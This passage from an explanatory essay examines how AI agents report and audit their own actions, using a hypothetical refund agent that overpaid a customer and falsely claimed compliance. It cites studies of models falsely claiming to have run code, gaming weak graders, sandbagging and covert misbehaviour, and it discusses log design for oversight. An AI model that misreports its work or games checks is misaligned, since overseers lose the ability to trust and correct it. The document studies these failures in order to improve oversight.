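In a much smaller study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) took ten announcements of code fixes on a live platform for AI agents and checked whether each fix was in the stated file. Four were not. Two of these were in a different file, and a third was in a file of the same name in another folder. The fourth failure could not be reproduced. A person operated the account that made the announcements, and Lei and Lei did all the checking themselves, so the study is weak evidence of how often agents make false claims. It does illustrate how a report can be wrong about where the work is even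 if someone did it.

### The refund log, read correctly

If all five steps go well, the agent can answer some questions from entries 1 to 7 and should decline others. The table assumes that the log holds every refund call the agent made.

| Question | Best answer from the log | Bank's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Did any refund exceed $200? | Yes, $240 to B | $240 to B |
| How many refund requests did the agent send? | Four, of which three came back as successful | Four payments |
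| How much did the shop pay out? | $440 or $520 | $520 |
| Did any customer get paid twice? | Possibly C | Yes, C |
| Why did B get $240? | No answer | No answer |

The agent could then replace entry 8 with a better message: "I sent four refund requests for three tickets. B's $240 refund was over the limit. My first request for C timed out, so C may have been paid twice. Please check with the bank."

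This corrects the false statement about the limit, and the manager now knows what to check next. The agent has still found only a reason to suspect the double payment, so an agent that reported "C was paid twice" would be right only by luck.

### Reading, recalling and introspecting

When an agent tells its manager what it did, it may be reading its log, recalling, or introspecting. An agent that recalls answers from whatever remains in its context, without looking anything up. This works while the context holds the whole session, but a harness may shorten or drop older messages to make room. An agent that introspects reports on its own internal workings, such as what it considered before making a payment. Only the log gives the manager something to check the answer against.

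*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) measured how well several of these approaches distinguish conversations in which a model misbehaved from those in which it didn't. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, sometimes misbehaved by, for example, claiming to have run code, changing its answer to please the user, or proposing a way to cheat on a coding test. The scores below are AUC values.

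| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the model about what it did | 0.776 |
| Have a more capable model read the transcript | 0.828 |
| Train the model to be more honest, then ask it | 0.864 |
| Train an "observer" role inside the same model | 0.907 |

Without special training, asking the model worked less well than having another model read the record. In one example, the model falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The researchers also trained an observer, a separate role in the same model that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. They trained it only for accuracy, by checking its answers against what the assistant did. In the same example, the observer identified the false claim.

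The observer may have an advantage because it shares the assistant's internal workings. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But the researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned to predict how this particular model behaves.

The advantage over outside readers also depends on how the answers are scored. The table uses the probabilities each model assigned to prepared answers. When the models reasoned first and then stated a probability, the observer scored 0.823, almost the same as the 0.822 scored by an outside model that read the transcript. The study covered only one model, whose reasoning was switched off in the conversations, and the test for cheating on code had only 40 cases. The table gives little reason to trust introspection over the log for an agent that hasn't been trained this way.

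### Why the agent paid $240

Entry 4 records an amount and a reply, but no reason. If the manager asks why B got $240, the agent might answer that the customer had waited a long time and it wanted to make up for the delay. The agent would be inferring this explanation after the fact from the log, the ticket and its general knowledge of refunds, and it could be wrong about the reason even if every fact it cites is right.

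*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson in which people gave plausible reasons for choosing one item over another, although those reasons had not driven the choice. Psychologists call this confabulation, which differs from lying because the speaker believes the explanation. The 2026 paper suggests that language models may do something structurally similar, since they produce plausible text whether or not it matches the cause of their behavior.

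A fuller log might include the reasoning the model wrote before it paid. That reasoning would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it still might not be what caused the payment. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tested this by altering an agent's reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. In one case, the researchers forced the agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and its final answer was almost identical to the original (similarity score 0.97). They concluded that the written reasoning was a justification added to an answer the model would have given anyway.

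That result could also mean that the model noticed the false premise and corrected it before reaching the right answer, which the experiments with inserted errors found that models can do. In that case, the reasoning might still have affected the answer when nobody interfered with it. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to check whether the agent rejected the false premise in its later steps or ignored it.

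*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, also from 2026, compared what models say they would do with what they do. Five models each answered 200 dilemmas about taking shortcuts, then worked on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, for a total of 600 attempts. Across 15 combinations of model and level of pressure, the models' stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to how often they cheated (a rank correlation of 0.30, with p = 0.27). Asking these models whether they would cheat would therefore have been a poor way to predict how often they did, though 15 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

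Explaining a mistake may not help a model avoid it either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared models' explanations of their errors with the same models' accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that they do not always match. A refund agent that explains that it "overlooked the limit" may still fail to apply the limit tomorrow.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can know about what causes its outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, states that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. The observer's results suggest this may be too strong, because a model that shared the assistant's workings did better than outside models with the same training data. The paper also argues that existing tests of whether explanations are faithful don't suit models' explanations of themselves, which,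 if true, is a reason for some caution about results on either side.

A self-audit can check whether an explanation is sound. In *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), an auditing step examines an agent's reasoning for faults such as missing assumptions, contradictions and unjustified inferences. It could reject "the customer waited a long time, so the limit did not apply", because the rule has no exception for delays. But the agent may have made up a sound argument after it acted, and this kind of check wouldn't reveal that.

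The log alone cannot show whether the delay mattered. To test that, the shop could run the agent several times on copies of ticket B with the delay removed. If it still paid $240, the delay was probably not the reason. The researchers who trained the observer used a similar method for part of the training. They edited a prompt, sampled the assistant's new answers and scored the observer's prediction of the change.

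### Training models to confess

Developers can train a model to report when it broke a rule, instead of relying on its ordinary reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this for GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a separate report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation cannot lower the reward for the original answer, so the model has no incentive to hide one to protect that reward.

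In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, a trick that could fool a grader poor at counting. In its confession, the model admitted it had not met the requirement. When OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to train both the answers and the confessions, the answers increasingly exploited the grader, while the confessions became more accurate.

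*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because the truth is usually easier to tell than an elaborate lie. An honest admission is also easy to check, because the model can point to what it did wrong.

Across OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This main figure counts all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so it is not the share of violations that the model hid. That share would be 8.8% if the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

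The failures matter more for the refund agent than the average does. OpenAI says that almost all of them came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. So the agent might confess if it knowingly ignored the limit, but not if it believed the limit allowed $240 or mistook the timeout for a failed payment, because it wouldn't know it had done anything wrong.

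Barak and colleagues describe two further limits. In a newer training run, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Many of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well. They also point out that a model that answers questions honestly may still leave out what nobody knew to ask about. The refund agent's confession would cover "at most $200 per refund", which is one of its instructions, but might never mention C, because its instructions don't include "pay each refund once".

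A related method trains agents to report themselves while they work. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved, and the rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6%.

### When a self-audit is worth running

A self-audit has advantages over a later review by someone else. It takes little more than an extra search and another response from the model, and the agent can run it before the manager acts on a false report. The agent can also check every entry in every session, while a human auditor with thousands of sessions may have to take a sample. A self-audit is best suited to slips visible in the log, such as the $240 refund, a test the agent never ran or a message it never sent.

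In *How an AI Agent Audited Itself*, a post on a site for software developers, Profiterole describes an agent of the same name that runs an online business. The agent had declared its strategy "frozen", meaning it should start no new projects. According to the post, it then compared this strategy with its log and found that it had created new content in five consecutive cycles, which nobody had noticed because the content looked fine. The post is anonymous and promotional, and its account has not been independently confirmed, so it is only an anecdote about how a self-audit might work at its best.

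The post then describes a short program that checks each logged action against a list of permitted ones. The shop could do much the same. The harness could retrieve all the entries, compare every amount with $200 in ordinary code, flag any refund request that got no reply, and hold back the closing message until the agent had dealt with each flag. The model would no longer choose the question, decide how much to read or judge the amounts. That would remove several of the errors described above, but it would also leave less of the audit to the agent.

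The manager can rely more on a self-audit that finds a problem than on one that finds none. If the agent reports that it paid B $240, the manager can open entry 4 and confirm it in seconds. To confirm a report that every refund was within the limit, the manager would have to check every refund in the log, which is the work the self-audit was supposed to save.

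## What happens when checking the log adds to the log

Suppose the manager doubts entry 8 and asks the refund agent to check the session. The agent searches its log and gets back entries 1 to 8, and the recorder logs the search as entry 9. The agent's check did not cover entry 9, and checking that entry would add entry 10.

"Recursion" can refer to two separate problems here. The first is incompleteness. A logged check can't cover the whole log, because the check adds to it. This affects any log that records its own readers, and it does little harm. The second is runaway growth, which happens when software reads new entries automatically and each reading causes more writing. This is avoidable, but it can fill a disk.

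### The entry that no query has read

| Self-query | Entries it returns | Entry it becomes | Entry still unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 1 to 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 1 to 10 | 11 | 11 |

However often the agent reads its log and records the reading, at least one entry remains unread. The recorder can log a query's result only after the query returns it. For any finite number of logged self-queries, the last entry that records a result is therefore written after all the queries have returned, so none of them can have returned that entry. This is true even if the agent runs several searches at once.

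Some recorders write one entry before an action and another after it, as is expected for certain payments in Sharif's draft. An agent's search of such a log could return the entry written before the search. From that entry, the agent would learn only that the search had begun, which it already knew. The result would go into a later entry that the agent had not read.

An entry can contain some true statements about itself, such as its own number, but in practice it can't contain its own fingerprint. The recorder computes the fingerprint from the entry's text, so adding the fingerprint changes the text, and the new text has a different fingerprint.

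A log entry could, in principle, contain its own fingerprint. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, there is about a 63% chance that at least one 64-character code, once inserted into a given entry, would match the fingerprint of the completed entry. But finding that code would take around 10^77 attempts. Recorders avoid the problem by storing each fingerprint outside the text it covers, for example in the next entry of a hash chain.

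### Stating the cut-off

An unread log entry is mainly a problem when a report seems to cover it. A report can avoid this by stating the query's cut-off, which is the last log entry the query covers. For example, "I checked entries 1 to 8, and the $240 refund in entry 4 was over the limit" gives entry 8 as the cut-off, so it stays true as the log grows.

An accurate check can still mislead if the agent doesn't state a cut-off. Suppose the agent searches its log (entry 9), refunds $300 on a new ticket, D (entry 10), and then tells the manager, "I checked my refunds, and only B's was over the limit." That was true when the agent searched, but the manager will probably assume it covers ticket D. If the agent had specified "entries 1 to 8", the manager would have known to look at entries 9 and 10.

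If nothing has happened since the search, the manager has only entry 9 to read. It records a search and no refund, so the $200 rule doesn't apply. The manager's reading adds nothing to the agent's log, although another system may record it. That system's log would then have an unread entry, and one could still ask who audits the auditor. But that entry would only show that someone read a log, which is much less worrying than an unread record of a payment.

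The agent can start its next check at entry 9, so that the check includes the record of the previous search. The unread part of the log therefore doesn't grow from one check to the next.

An entry number makes a better cut-off than a time, because entries can arrive late. Amazon Web Services' *Enabling Amazon S3 server access logging* says that the first logs may take a few hours to arrive after a customer turns logging on. With such a delay, a noon check meant to cover everything before noon could miss events from that morning. If the recorder numbers entries as they arrive, a late entry gets a number after the cut-off, and the next check will pick it up.

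### Royce's map and Breuer's observer

Two arguments from outside computing seem to threaten any attempt at self-description, so it is worth checking whether they apply to a log.

The older one comes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce. In his 1899 essay *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, he imagined a perfectly exact map of England drawn on a levelled piece of English ground. Because the map is part of the surface of England, it must show itself. The smaller map inside it must show itself too, and so on without end. Royce argued that if an observer ever found a last map with no map inside it, the map of England would be imperfect.

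Royce called a system self-representative if its elements correspond one to one with the elements of only part of it. Following the mathematician Richard Dedekind, he used this property to define infinite systems. A finite log can't have this property. For example, the entries in a log of nine can't correspond one to one with only eight of them.

But Royce's map has to show England with the map already on it, while a self-query only has to cover the entries before it. Entry 9 can hold an exact copy of entries 1 to 8, just as a map on English ground can show England exactly as it was before anyone drew the map. Entry 9 also leaves those entries unchanged, whereas drawing a map alters the ground.

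In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that a physical observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. This is true of classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or by chance.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains why, in the classical case, an observer that is part of a system can't distinguish all of the system's states. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole system, so at least two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, and the observer can't tell them apart. For example, if the system is two switches and the observer is one of them, the system has four possible states and the observer has two, so the observer can't be in a different state for each of the four.

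Breuer's result concerns *present* states. Entry 4 records a payment that is already over, and that record stays the same however reading it changes the agent. The result does mean that the agent cannot tell apart every possible present state of a shop that includes the agent itself, but checking a $200 limit doesn't require that. The agent does need enough room in its context for the entries it reads, which is an ordinary engineering constraint.

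Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a related conclusion with a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a supposed answer to construct a case where that answer is wrong. He showed that an observer cannot perfectly observe some of its own properties, even though each has a definite yes-or-no answer.

In a rough version for the refund agent, the manager asks it to write "yes" or "no" in entry 9 to answer whether entry 9 contains "no". If the agent writes "yes", entry 9 does not contain "no", so the answer is wrong. If it writes "no", entry 9 does contain "no", so the answer is also wrong. The manager can read entry 9 afterwards and answer correctly, and so can the agent in entry 10. The problem arises only because the question is about its own answer. If the manager asks whether entry 4 was over $200, the agent can write "yes" without changing entry 4.

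All of this assumes that past entries stay fixed. If the recorder stamped each entry with the time it was last read, reading entry 4 would change entry 4, and the agent's copy could be out of date as soon as it arrived. An append-only log prevents this, so neither Royce's argument nor Breuer's rules out an accurate reading of entries 1 to 8.

### When every reading causes more writing

Runaway growth requires a program that reads every new entry as it arrives, perhaps to copy it into storage or to scan it for breaches. It also requires a recorder that logs what this program does. Let g be the number of new entries that each entry read produces. Reading the original N entries produces N × g new ones, reading those produces N × g², and so on:

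new entries in round k = N × g^k

The total after n rounds, including the original entries, is N × (1 + g + g² + … + g^n). If g is less than 1, the total approaches N / (1 − g). The table starts from the shop's eight entries.

| g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 20 | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 168 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 8,388,608 | 16,777,208 |

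At g = 0.5 the total tends towards 2N, which is 16 here. This could happen if the program reads entries in pairs and the recorder writes one entry per pair. Since the recorder can't write half an entry, the log would stop at 15. The last entry would have no pair and so would remain unread, as the incompleteness argument implies.

At g = 1 the log keeps growing at a steady rate. At g = 2 each round adds twice as many entries as the one before, so a single starting entry leads to 1,048,576 new ones in round 20.

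The rounds also take longer as they get bigger. A program that reads 10,000 entries a second at g = 2 creates 20,000 new ones a second, so its backlog grows by 10,000 a second and it never catches up. The log grows at a steady rate rather than doubling every second.

By contrast, each self-query made on demand adds one entry, whether it reads eight entries or 8,000. Nothing reads the new entry until somebody makes another query.

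Those entries can still grow too large. The shop's harness logs the result of each call, so entry 9 might contain the full text of entries 1 to 8, which would roughly double the size of the log. A second search of the whole log would return all of that and double the log again. After 20 such searches, a 2-kilobyte log would grow to about 2 gigabytes, although the model's context would fill up long before then.

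The result would look a little like Royce's map, with copies inside copies, except that the innermost copy would contain only the original eight entries. The recorder can avoid this by storing the range of entries returned and a fingerprint of their text instead of the text itself.

### The Linux audit daemon

Linux had a problem with runaway log growth in 2005. According to SUSE's *The Linux Audit Framework*, Linux's audit framework collects information about security-relevant events so that someone can later determine whether anyone violated the security policies, and who did. The kernel produces the records, and a background program, or daemon, called auditd reads them through a socket, a channel for passing messages, and writes them to disk.

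In May 2005 the developers were testing code that dealt with socket calls, which auditd itself makes when it collects a record. In *audit.44 kernel*, a message to the project's mailing list, David Woodhouse (2005) reported that auditd was logging its own actions and that the process "soon descended into insanity". Auditd generated two new entries for every one it read from the socket, so g in the formula was 2.

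He exempted the daemon. The kernel already had auditd's process identification number, so it could check for that number and skip the audit record. Woodhouse titled the change "Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes? Nobody does." The Latin, from the Roman poet Juvenal, is usually translated as "Who will guard the guards themselves?" The only explanation Woodhouse added was that "it gets very silly" if auditd records its own actions.

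The next release, dated the same day, restored a limit on the backlog of audit records. Such a limit can protect the machine's memory, but it doesn't stop the loop. Once records about auditd fill the queue, there may be no room for a record of a real intrusion.

The exemption turned out to be incomplete. On 15 June Steve Grubb, another participant on the mailing list, described a rule to record every system call by processes not linked to a logged-in user. (A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file.) The records tended to include auditd's own activity. Woodhouse (2005), in *audit system still audits auditd*, admitted that the kernel had been excluding auditd only at the end of each system call.

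Woodhouse's new patch put the check inside the filters that compare actions with the audit rules. If the process was auditd, the filter stopped before applying any rule. He committed the change on 20 June, with a title that began "Really exempt auditd".

The current kernel source keeps the exemption. The filters for ordinary system calls, for files, and for a newer interface called io_uring all test whether the process is the audit daemon and return immediately if it is.

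The exemption applies only to the process registered as the daemon. If an administrator opens the finished log with a different program, the kernel can still record that if the rules call for it. The same distinction is useful for AI agents, because an organization can exempt the recorder's own writing without exempting the agent's queries of its own log, though whether it should record those queries is a separate question.

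### A storage bucket that logs to itself

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets and can log requests to a bucket. The logs are also files, so they must be stored in a bucket too. Amazon lets customers store them in the bucket being logged, but warns that this causes "an infinite loop of logs".

The loop starts when a customer opens a file and S3 writes a log file about the request into the same bucket. Writing that log file is itself a request to the bucket, so S3 logs it in another file, and so on. AWS doesn't charge for turning logging on, but it does charge for storing log files, so the customer pays to store every file the loop creates.

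AWS gives no growth rate. One log file can hold many records, which should slow the loop, but each new file still needs a record somewhere. If S3 keeps delivering that record even when it has nothing else to deliver, the loop should eventually produce files at a low, steady rate, closer to g = 1 than to the doubling that Woodhouse saw.

AWS recommends sending the logs to a different bucket and leaving logging turned off there. A customer might reasonably ask how to log access to that second bucket. The accepted answer to this question on an AWS forum, in *How to set access log output for access log output bucket*, is that the chain has to end at some bucket without access logging, since the alternative is a circular reference and runaway logging. The answer suggests protecting the last bucket in other ways:

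- keep old versions of its files
- require a second proof of identity before anyone deletes something
- restrict who has access, and don't give them permission to delete

It also points out that CloudTrail, a separate AWS logging service, can still help to identify requests to the last bucket.

### Five ways to stop the growth

Remedies include exempting the recorder, using a separate log, stopping at a fixed cut-off, reading entries in batches, and limiting how many layers of reading the recorder logs. In the table, depth 1 means reading about the agent's actions, depth 2 means reading about that reading, and so on.

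| Remedy | Effect on growth | What goes unrecorded or unread |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the recorder | Its own actions produce no entries | Everything the exemption covers |
| Use a separate log | Reading no longer adds to the original log | Access to the last log in the chain |
| Stop at a fixed cut-off | Each run ends, but the next may be longer | Entries after the cut-off, until the next run |
| Read in batches | Divides g by the batch size, if each batch produces as many entries as one reading did | Possibly an incomplete last batch |
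| Log only to depth d | The total stops at N × (1 + g + … + g^d) | Reading deeper than d |

Exemption is simple, but the shop must choose carefully what to exempt. Linux exempts the whole auditd process, which is a separate program for handling audit records. An agent's harness may both write the log and send refund requests to the bank, so exempting the whole harness would also keep the refunds out of the log. The shop should exempt only the act of writing an entry, or move the recorder into a program that does nothing else.

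Recording reads of log A in a separate log B stops the growth, unless a program that reads log B adds entries to log A. In that case, both logs keep growing.

A fixed cut-off makes a single run finite, but it doesn't by itself stop the growth from one run to the next. Suppose a program runs every night, reads whatever is new, and produces two entries for each one it reads. If it reads 8 entries on the first night, it will read 16 on the second and 32 on the third. These are the same rounds as before, with a day between them. To stop the growth, the program also has to skip entries that its own reading produced or get g below 1.

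Batching is one way to do that. If auditd had read ten entries at a time and still produced two new entries per reading, g would have been 0.2, and the total would have tended towards 1.25N. This depends on the program waiting for a full batch. Many programs process whatever has arrived when a timer runs out, so that entries don't wait indefinitely. A final batch of one entry would then produce two more, the next batch would produce another two, and the log would keep growing slowly forever.

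A depth limit caps the size of the log even when g is 2. With eight original entries, logging to depth 1 gives 24 entries in total, and logging to depth 2 gives 56. The recorder has to label each entry with its depth, and the limit may fail if a label is wrong.

The shop needs very little of this for on-demand self-queries. It can log one short entry per search, without the returned text, and have the agent state its cut-off in the report. If the shop also runs a monitor that automatically reads every entry, a depth limit of 1 would be sensible. The recorder would then log that the monitor read entry 4, but not that the monitor read the resulting entry.

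## Should an agent's queries about itself be recorded?

Recording the refund agent's self-queries is practical for the shop, since each search adds only one short log entry if the recorder leaves out the returned text. As for whether the shop should record them, security standards already mostly call for recording when people read logs.

### The rules for people who read logs

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, list functions that a product may offer. One, FAU_SAR.1, lets authorised users read the audit records. A product that offers this function and also generates audit records should be able to log "reading of information from the audit records".

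How much a product has to log depends on the level of detail set in its specification. The lowest level, "minimal", doesn't include reads. The "basic" level includes successful and failed reads, and only the "detailed" level includes search parameters. A product built to the basic level could therefore show that someone searched the log but not what they searched for.

Microsoft's *Audit Categories and Events* describes how an older version of Windows met these requirements. Windows wrote event 578 when someone opened the Security log or tried and failed to open it. It also wrote event 578 for other actions that used the same privilege, such as changing the audit policy. No event recorded search parameters, so an investigator with only event 578 could not tell which entries anyone had read.

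Firms that handle payment cards face a stricter rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires that "audit logs capture all access to audit logs" (Requirement 10.2.1.3). The stated reason is that malicious users often try to alter logs to hide what they did, and a record of access lets the firm trace possible tampering to an individual account. Bartels's *PCI Requirement 10.2.3* (2018), which uses the rule's older number, explains that assessors ask to see the log entries this access creates.

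The risk of tampering is only a weak reason to record the refund agent's queries, because that agent can read the log but not write to it. An agent that can rewrite its own transcript, as some coding agents can, might also erase the record of its access. Recording self-queries therefore has to be justified by other reasons.

### Readers and recorders

Linux exempts its audit daemon from the audit log. This is consistent with the purpose of a rule that logs capture all access to logs, which is to identify people who read or alter the log. The daemon is a recorder, and each entry a recorder writes is already evidence of the writing, so a second entry would add almost nothing. Reading an entry doesn't change the log, so it leaves no trace unless the recorder logs it.

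The exemption doesn't cover interruptions to logging. The payment card standard requires a record of when anyone starts, stops or pauses logging, because malicious users commonly turn it off before they act.

An agent that makes a self-query is a reader, and the standards mostly allow for readers that are software:

- The Common Criteria count "external IT entities" as users, alongside human users.
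- DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), part of a standard for medical imaging, defines an entry type called "Audit Log Used" for "a person or process" that reads an audit log.
- The payment card standard mentions employees, contractors and vendors but not software. However, the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* state that AI systems must meet any of its requirements that apply, and they point to the logging rules in particular.

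The medical image archive dcm4chee already writes an "Audit Log Used" entry when someone reads the audit repository through the archive's proxy, according to dcm4chee's *Audit Log Used*. Reading the repository by another route would presumably not create an entry. The same could happen at the shop if the agent had both a search tool and direct access to the log file, so the recorder has to cover every route by which the agent can read the log.

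### The case for recording

The argument for recording self-queries has four premises, and they carry different weight.

A self-query is an action that the agent takes by calling a tool, just as it does to read a ticket or pay a refund. Nian and colleagues include database queries among the actions that an auditor needs in the record, and searching a log is much the same. If the recorder logs every tool call, the shop would have to make a special exception to leave self-queries out. Whoever wants that exception has to argue for it, though it could still be justified.

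A self-query can also change what the agent knows and does next. Suppose customer C writes again to say that no refund has arrived. The agent searches its log, finds the timeout in entry 6, and pays C a third $80. An investigator would find this payment unexplained unless the search was also recorded. The record would let them see that the agent had just read about the timeout, and ask why it disregarded the successful retry in entry 7.

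*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log how retrieved information influences an agent's decisions. Many self-queries will have no influence, but the recorder has to write each entry before the agent's next action, when it's too early to tell which ones will.

The third premise is that a record shows whether a claimed check took place. Suppose entry 8 had been "I checked my log: three refunds, all within the limit". If the recorder captures every self-query and there is no search before entry 8, the agent didn't check. If the recorder captures none of them, the missing entry shows nothing. For cases in between, let p be the manager's estimate, before looking at the log, of the probability that the agent searched, and let c be the share of searches that the recorder captures. Assuming that the recorder never logs a search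 that didn't happen:

P(searched, given no entry) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The table starts from p = 50%.

| Share of searches captured (c) | Probability that the agent searched, given no entry |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A recorder that captures half of all searches therefore gives the manager only a modest reason to doubt the agent's claim. The shop gets most of the benefit by making sure nearly every search goes through the recorder.

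Who writes the entry also matters. In the external-email example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's log held a confirmation from its own chat interface, but that did not replace the missing approval. Similarly, if the agent writes "log checked" in its own notes, it only repeats its claim and gives the manager no evidence that it searched the log.

Finally, a record of the agent's queries can show what the agent had seen when it reported. If the agent wrongly tells the manager that every refund was within the limit, the error could have several causes, each with a different remedy.

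| Record before the false report | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The agent relied on its memory of the session | Require a search before each report |
| A search that returned entries 5 to 7 | The search missed the $240 | Change how the tool selects entries |
| A search that returned entries 1 to 8 | The agent misjudged the $240 or misreported it | Compare the amounts in ordinary code |

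In the middle row, entry 4 might still have been in the model's context from earlier in the session, so a search that missed it doesn't prove that the agent had no access to the $240. The record shows what the search returned, which may be less than everything the agent could read.

The argument for recording self-queries depends mostly on the premises about claimed checks and about what the agent had seen, because without a record of the search an investigator would usually have only the agent's word for either. A manager who asks for a self-audit is relying on it. If nobody ever relied on one, it would be reasonable to drop the records of self-queries.

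### The case against recording

The most obvious drawback of recording these queries is noise. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016) describes security teams with more log data than they can process, and firms that decide active monitoring isn't worth the expense. Agents could make this worse. PolicyLayer, which offers software for limiting agents' tool calls, warns that an agent stuck in a retry loop could query its audit trail thousands of times a minute.

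A self-query that a manager asks for adds only one entry to the log, and readers who aren't interested in searches can filter them out by type. The shop can also cap the rate. PolicyLayer's example limit of 10 calls a minute allows at most 14,400 a day. Sudden bursts of searches are worth recording because they suggest that the agent is stuck. Clutter is a bigger concern when software reads the log on a schedule, and a daily total of those reads may be enough.

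Storage is a smaller problem if the recorder keeps only a fingerprint of each result. If each entry is 1 kilobyte, 1,000 self-queries a day add about 365 megabytes a year. But an investigator can check a fingerprint only while the original entries exist. If the shop deletes the session's entries after 90 days and keeps entry 9 for a year, the fingerprint will be of little use for the last nine months.

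The objection about private data is harder to answer. Ticket B's complaint may contain the customer's name, address and reasons for wanting a refund. If the recorder copies the complaint into entry 9, the shop has another copy to protect and perhaps to erase later. The payment card standard advises firms to store only essential information in their logs for this reason. The recorder can avoid the copy by storing a fingerprint of the complaint instead. To stop anyone from guessing a short result from its fingerprint, the recorder can add a secret random value to the result before computing the fingerprint, and give that value only to an investigator.

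The agent's question and conclusion can also contain private data. "Did I refund the woman on Elm Road who has cancer?" would put a customer's illness in the log even if the recorder stored no results. The shop can tell the agent to use ticket letters in place of personal details, but it can't be certain the agent will always do so, so some risk remains wherever the recorder keeps free text. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes logs for some agent workflows that include details such as the time, the model and the tool names, but leave out prompts, responses and tool content. Doing the same would reduce the shop's risk, but it would also lose part of the evidence.

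Recording queries also changes some counts. Four of the log's first eight entries, or 50%, are refund requests. Once the recorder adds the query as entry 9, the share falls to 44%, although the agent has made no payments in between. Two managers who ask the same question a minute apart could therefore get different answers.

The agent can avoid this by stating which entries it covered ("four of entries 1 to 8") or by counting only a stated type of action, such as refund requests. Leaving self-queries out of the log wouldn't make the counts more accurate, because the agent would still have made the search and a total of "all actions" would be wrong by one. The only awkward case is a question about the searches themselves, such as "how many times have you checked your log?", where the agent has to state whether it is counting the current search.

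The last objection is that agents may run checks for show. If the shop treats a logged self-query as a sign of good work, or the agent's developers reward it for making one, the agent may learn to search its log before every report and ignore the results. The council's *AI Principles* describe a similar worst case, in which an AI system that reviews logs keeps reporting that everything is fine when some areas need attention.

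A good record can expose some of these empty checks. If entry 9 shows that the search returned entries 1 to 8 and the agent concluded that no refund was over $200, anyone can open entry 4 and see that the conclusion is false. But if the conclusion is true, no one can tell from the record whether the agent used the results or would have written the same thing without them. This objection is a good reason not to measure quality by the number of self-queries, but a weaker reason not to record them, since an empty check is even harder to detect without a record.

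### Four policies

The shop could record self-queries in the same log as the agent's other actions, record them in a separate access log, write a periodic summary, or keep no record. The table compares what an investigator could establish later under each option, assuming the recorder captures every search and, in the first two rows, writes full entries.

| Policy | That the agent checked before it reported | That the agent did not check | What the search returned |
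|---|---|---|---|
| Same log | Yes, from the order of the entries | Yes | Yes |
| Separate access log | Yes, if the investigator can match the two logs | Yes | Yes |
| Periodic summary | No, only the number of checks in the period | Only if the total is zero | No |
| No record | No | No | No |

A separate access log must show whether the search came before the report. Timestamps can do this if both logs use the same clock. Entry numbers are more reliable, so each entry in the access log should include the number of the latest entry in the action log. For example, if the access log records a search when the latest action log entry was 7, the search came before the report in action log entry 8.

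The separate access log also needs its own protection. Self-queries recorded in the main log become part of its hash chain, so an outside witness's fingerprint can reveal a deletion. If someone deleted an unprotected access log, the main chain would remain intact and checking it would not reveal the deletion. The advantage of a separate log is that the shop can restrict it to fewer people, which helps if the questions may contain private data.

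A summary doesn't show which sessions included a self-query. Suppose the shop runs 200 sessions in a day and the summary shows a total of 150 self-queries. If no session had more than one, three-quarters of the sessions included a self-query, but an investigator still couldn't tell whether the session with ticket B was among them. If some sessions had several, the investigator wouldn't know the share either.

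For the refund agent, recording self-queries in the action log seems best. It makes few of them, and an investigator will most want to know their order relative to payments and reports. A separate log makes more sense for an agent that searches constantly or handles sensitive records, and a summary is probably enough for routine automated reads that no report relies on.

### What the entry should contain

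Existing formats record who read a log but little about what they looked for or found. The payment card standard requires each log entry to identify the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, where it originated, and the data or resource affected. DICOM's "Audit Log Used" entry requires similar details, including the address of the log. These fields may be enough to trace an intruder, but an entry for an agent's query about itself should also include the question, the range searched, whether the results were complete, a fingerprint of the results, and the agent's conclusion.

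Suppose the manager doubts entry 8 and asks the agent to check the session. A good entry 9 would look like this:

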